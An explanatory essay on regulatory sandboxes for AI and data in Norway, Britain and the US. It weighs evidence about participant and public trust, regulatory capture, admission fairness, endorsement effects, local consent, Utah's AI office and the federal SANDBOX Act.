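Norway's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, commissioned consultants to evaluate its AI sandbox. Their report, *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023), drew on 25 interviews: six with participants, 13 with outside experts and other organisations, four with the ministries that funded the scheme, and two with Datatilsynet staff.

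The participants were very positive. They valued having a critical partner who questioned their assumptions, and one said that developing a product in a legal grey area would otherwise have been a great risk. Some thought lawyers could have given part of the same advice, but several felt Datatilsynet's assessment carried more weight. Participants also wanted more technical expertise, and several complained that Datatilsynet took too long to approve the final reports.

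The outside experts doubted that the lessons spread widely. Several said the lessons mainly reached "the congregation", people who already followed Datatilsynet's work. One participant knew of larger companies that were wary of talking to the authority at all.

Six interviews can show that the relationship worked for some companies that entered, but not that the sandbox created the trust, because a company that distrusted Datatilsynet would probably not have applied. One Norwegian participant, whose company sells security tools, told a panel that exposing a system to a regulator carries a risk: "You could get shut down." IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he went ahead because Datatilsynet had been approachable for years, so his trust predated the sandbox.

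In 2024 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reported that 14 participants in its data-protection sandbox had given its team an average of 9.1 out of 10 for the application phase, and 13 had given it 9.7 for the planning phase. Eight completed a survey after their projects ended. All eight agreed that they better understood how to comply with the law, and nearly all reported significant savings. Two put their savings at between £100,000 and £499,999.

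These are good ratings for a free expert service, but the ICO collected them itself, left out rejected applicants, and surveyed companies it might later investigate. In a wider survey in July 2025, only 34% of organisations that knew of the ICO agreed that its work reduces compliance costs, according to the ICO's *Objective 2*. The sandbox may have helped its participants more than ordinary guidance helps other companies, or it may have attracted those with the most to gain.

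Organisations give stronger evidence of trust when they raise a question whose answer could end their project. Paul and Åm (2025) describe several such cases from Norway in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology gave 15 staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant with access to their documents and email. The project found that if a student emailed to ask for exam adjustments on health grounds, the assistant would receive the health information too. The university decided against full deployment.

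Oslo's public transport company, Ruter, used its project to examine whether it would be legally responsible for personal data that its journey app kept on passengers' own phones. Its willingness to raise the question may suggest that it did not fear the regulator. But Ruter and the university are public bodies, and a start-up with one product has more to lose from an unwelcome answer.

There is less evidence from energy, and CEPA's evaluation of Ofgem's Innovation Link also drew only on organisations that had used the service. In transport, trust between a regulator and a company can fail quickly. California suspended Cruise's permits partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented what happened in a crash.

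### Authorities that have to rely on each other

A sandbox run by one authority can expose a problem that only another can solve. An expert told the Norwegian evaluators that one project stopped because of rules controlled by a different ministry. The evaluators recommended more systematic cooperation with other bodies, including the national directorates for digitalisation and health.

The ICO reached a similar conclusion about its own scheme in July 2026. UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026) reported that the regulator considers existing sandboxes poorly suited to issues where several regulators must balance risks. In September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concluded that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates their work.

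Energy and transport trials are especially prone to this problem. The car-charging trial needs Ofgem to accept the ICO's view of the household data, and a driverless shuttle needs a city to accept a national authority's view of the vehicle. If the authorities repeat each other's checks, the company goes through two slow approvals and the authorities don't learn to rely on each other.

In August 2023 California's utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo expand paid driverless rides in San Francisco despite objections from city officials, whose fire department had complained about cars obstructing its crews. The city challenged the Waymo decision in court that December. California's permits are not a sandbox, and state officials could lawfully overrule the city. But a joint trial with agreed measures, such as the number of blocked fire engines, would at least have given both sides the same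 facts.

Cooperation can also protect regulators from a misleading company. In the Cruise case, the California DMV said another agency had alerted it to the dragging. Such contacts are better evidence of trust between authorities than the number of meetings, but the Norwegian and British evaluations did not measure them.

### Does the public become more trusting?

National surveys show little trust in driverless vehicles. In January 2025 the American Automobile Association found that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one, up from 9% a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to. In a YouGov poll that October, almost 60% of British respondents said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. If price and convenience were equal, 85% would choose a human driver.

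People view driverless taxis more favourably where they are common. In San Francisco, support for them rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, according to polls by GrowSF, a local political group founded by technology workers. The increase fits the idea that people get used to vehicles they see every day. However, opponents still outnumbered supporters in 2023, after years of test cars on the city's streets. Between the polls, Cruise stopped operating in the city and Waymo opened its service to everyone. Residents may therefore have responded to a better service, and more exposure to a bad one might have reduced support.

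The research company J.D. Power reported in 2025 that about three-quarters of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in the technology, compared with about a fifth of those who had not. Much of that gap could have existed before the rides, because nervous people are less likely to book a robotaxi.

Researchers need to choose the passengers to separate the two explanations. The Department for Transport's *Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023) recruited residents of three English areas to try self-driving vehicles, and many became more comfortable with the idea. That is better evidence that a ride changes minds, but the participants also discussed the technology, which may have changed their views too. They were also volunteers, so the result is weak evidence of how a cyclist would feel about meeting the same vehicle at a junction.

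None of these surveys isolates the effect of a sandbox. Researchers could do so by polling two similar towns before a trial, holding the trial in one of them under published conditions, and polling both again afterwards. They should survey pedestrians and cyclists as well as passengers, and ask whether they know who supervises the trial and where to complain.

Rising trust isn't always a good result. If Californians became more cautious about freeway rides after Waymo's cars entered a closed section, they were responding sensibly to evidence. A scheme that kept trust high by not disclosing such incidents would be worse than one that disclosed them.

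The number of customers who leave an energy trial is a poor measure of trust, because people also leave for unrelated reasons, such as changing supplier.

### Can a regulator be too helpful?

Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A sandbox raises this risk in one respect, because officials spend months trying to make a company's project work. Paul and Åm examined the Norwegian scheme's documents and interviewed three Datatilsynet officials, who described the shift from watchdog to partner as a new way of working.

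Datatilsynet enforces privacy law, but it has also helped sandbox applicants seek changes to the law. In the welfare agency NAV's project, it doubted the legal basis for training the sick-leave model and advised creating a sufficient one. An official said that when the law hindered innovation, the team would raise the matter with the ministry. In another project, on software that tracks how pupils learn, Datatilsynet advised the developers to use a pending change to the Education Act to secure a legal basis.

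A reasonable defence is that Parliament makes the final decision and that a regulator should report any gap it finds in the law. Datatilsynet also gave participants unwelcome answers. It publicly objected that PrevBot, a police project to detect the grooming of children in online chats, had no legal basis for processing live conversations. It had also banned Norway's contact-tracing app during the pandemic, before the sandbox opened.

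Sandbox work also risks displacing enforcement. In 2023, Datatilsynet had 68 staff, received more than 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections. Each sandbox project takes up about half of a manager's time while it runs and usually involves two other specialists. Officials told Paul and Åm that they sometimes had to give up enforcement work, and that they were unlikely to inspect a project after it had finished.

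Paul and Åm do not show that Datatilsynet has treated former participants more gently, and three interviews with officials could hardly reveal it. Comparing how often the authority investigates former participants and similar outsiders after equally serious complaints would test this. Meanwhile, a regulator can reduce the risk of leniency by giving later enforcement decisions to staff who did not work on the project. Steering groups also help if they are truly independent. The steering group for Ofgem's technical sandbox may catch a badly chosen project, but it is less likely to challenge Ofgem, which will chair it.

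The British campaign group Open Rights Group makes a related criticism of the ICO. In *Reset the ICO*, it reports that one of 25,582 complaints in 2024 led to regulatory action, and it accuses the regulator of protecting the powerful. The group is campaigning for a stricter regulator, and a complaint can end without formal action for good reasons. Still, the same regulator's sandbox scored over nine out of ten. Companies may like a regulator for the same restraint that makes complainants distrust it.

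### Who gets a place

A place in a sandbox brings free advice and the regulator's attention, so admission can distort competition even if officials act fairly. Datatilsynet received 63 applications in its first four rounds, 41 of them from private organisations, and accepted 13. But nine of the 16 projects completed by the end of 2024 were explicitly about public services or administration, and four more touched on the public sector.

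Officials said they had not intended this. They preferred mature projects with public value and partners able to commit staff, and Norway's large public bodies meet those conditions more easily than start-ups. The same criteria in energy would favour big suppliers and network companies. Being able to spare a lawyer and an engineer for six months may be enough to give an applicant an advantage, even without friends in the regulator.

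Competition for places also varies widely. The ICO accepted ten of about 65 applications to the first phase of its sandbox, according to Research Live's *ICO releases first two regulatory sandbox reports*. Norway received 25 applications in its first round and six in its fourth. When few companies apply, favouritism matters less, but the regulator has a narrower range of projects to learn from.

The usual response to concerns about trust is to publish the admission criteria. CIPL recommends transparent entry and exit criteria and choosing the projects with the most public benefit. Norway publishes its criteria, and an outside group that includes the equality ombud helps judge each project's value to society. But Datatilsynet's management makes the final choice, and the public cannot fully see how it applies the criteria. Officials who spoke to Paul and Åm would not give details of projects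 they had excluded as clearly illegal or harmful.

Published criteria make blatant favouritism easier to spot, but a criterion such as "public benefit" leaves much room for judgement. Regulators could publish a short reason for each decision, with rejected companies' names removed. They could also reserve places for small companies, or draw lots among applicants who meet the standard.

### When a test looks like approval

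Regulators say that admission to a sandbox is not an endorsement. The ICO tells participants that its advice does not amount to approval of their product and that being in the sandbox will not prevent legal action. Datatilsynet marks its exit reports as guidance only.

Companies nonetheless value being associated with a sandbox. One Norwegian participant said that the sandbox made it possible to launch, to market the product and to approach customers. Private participants welcomed the publicity from joining Datatilsynet's webinars and podcasts. In British finance, start-ups raised more money after entering the FCA's sandbox, possibly because investors treated admission as a sign of quality.

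Regulators partly encourage this reading. The ICO has listed "increased consumer trust" among the benefits of its sandbox, reasoning that participants appear accountable. A regulator that advertises this benefit can hardly expect customers to give participation no weight. A passenger who reads that a shuttle is "in the government's sandbox" may well assume the government has declared it safe.

A disclaimer in the participation agreement does little for a passenger, who will never read it. A regulator could instead control the wording that companies use in advertising and require a plain notice on the vehicle or in the app, such as "This is a trial. The regulator has not approved this service." It could also publish a list of projects it has stopped, because customers have some reason to treat entry to the sandbox as approval if every known participant has succeeded.

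Exit reports help build trust if they contain bad news. Norway requires participants to accept publication before they enter, and its report on PrevBot sets out the legal objections. Paul and Åm's interviewees thought that the EU's AI sandboxes would be more secretive. CIPL, whose members are mostly companies, stresses protecting confidential information to maintain trust. Publication and confidentiality can both build trust, the first among the public and the second among companies. A report can omit trade secrets without harming the public, but not the regulator's main doubts about a product.

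### People who live where trials run

A household that refuses to join a charging trial can still be affected by it, because it shares a cable with its neighbours. People on a street have even less choice about whether an automated vehicle drives past them. They may bear the risk while the passengers, the company and perhaps another city benefit.

Requiring local consent is one way to build trust. In Britain, licensing authorities must agree to taxi-like driverless services, which gives residents an indirect say through their councils. A seat for consumer groups on a steering group gives residents a weaker say, since a national organisation may know little about a particular street.

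Regulators can also ask the public directly about sandboxes. The ICO (2026) reported in January that a citizens' jury, a small panel of residents who hear evidence before giving their views, was considering a new kind of sandbox. It would let companies test products under temporary exemptions from data-protection law, which the existing scheme cannot do. MLex (2026) reported that in July the ICO concluded this was feasible, but only with new legislation and safeguards for individual rights and the ICO's own independence. The ICO also said that public trust needed careful attention.

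*UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that about 36 organisations might use the new scheme by 2040, which is fewer than three a year. With so few trials, the regulator could consult the people affected by each one instead of relying on a single jury's view of the whole idea. Consultation before a trial is more useful if residents can change something, such as the hours of operation or the conditions for stopping.

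### Utah and the SANDBOX Act

The United States is now testing how far these safeguards matter, although its examples come mostly from outside energy and transport. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which signs individual agreements with companies. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes how officials adjust the oversight to each company while they study where the state might need more regulation.

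One of Utah's early agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. In 2025 the state passed a law that requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts the sale of users' data. This weakens the criticism that sandboxes only remove rules. In January 2026 Utah announced a riskier trial, in which Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system acts alone.

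The gradual handover resembles the stages in Singapore and California and gives officials a natural point to stop. But the office both recruits and supervises companies, a combination that critics worry could lead to regulatory capture. Neither trial measures whether patients, or Utah residents generally, trust the state more as a result.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. Under the bill, a company could ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal regulations that hinder its AI product. Each waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. The agency responsible for the rule would review the request, but if it missed its deadline, the White House office would presume it had no objection. A company could also appeal an agency's refusal to the White House office.

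Supporters argue that companies need one place to go when old rules block a new product, and that agencies have little reason to hurry. The appeal addresses a weakness of many sandboxes, where the authority that wrote a rule also decides whether to relax it. Critics think the bill has a larger purpose. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the bill as "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

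The two schemes differ most in who can refuse a company's request. Utah's office negotiates terms with one company at a time under state law. Under the federal bill, a White House office without engineers who understand a safety rule could take the decision from an agency that has them. For example, NHTSA now decides whether a manufacturer may sell vehicles without a standard safety feature. If the bill let the manufacturer also seek relief from the White House office, NHTSA would have less reason to share its doubts candidly with that office, and the public would find it harder to tell who had judged the vehicle safe.

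By early December 2026 there was no sign that Congress had passed the bill. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.
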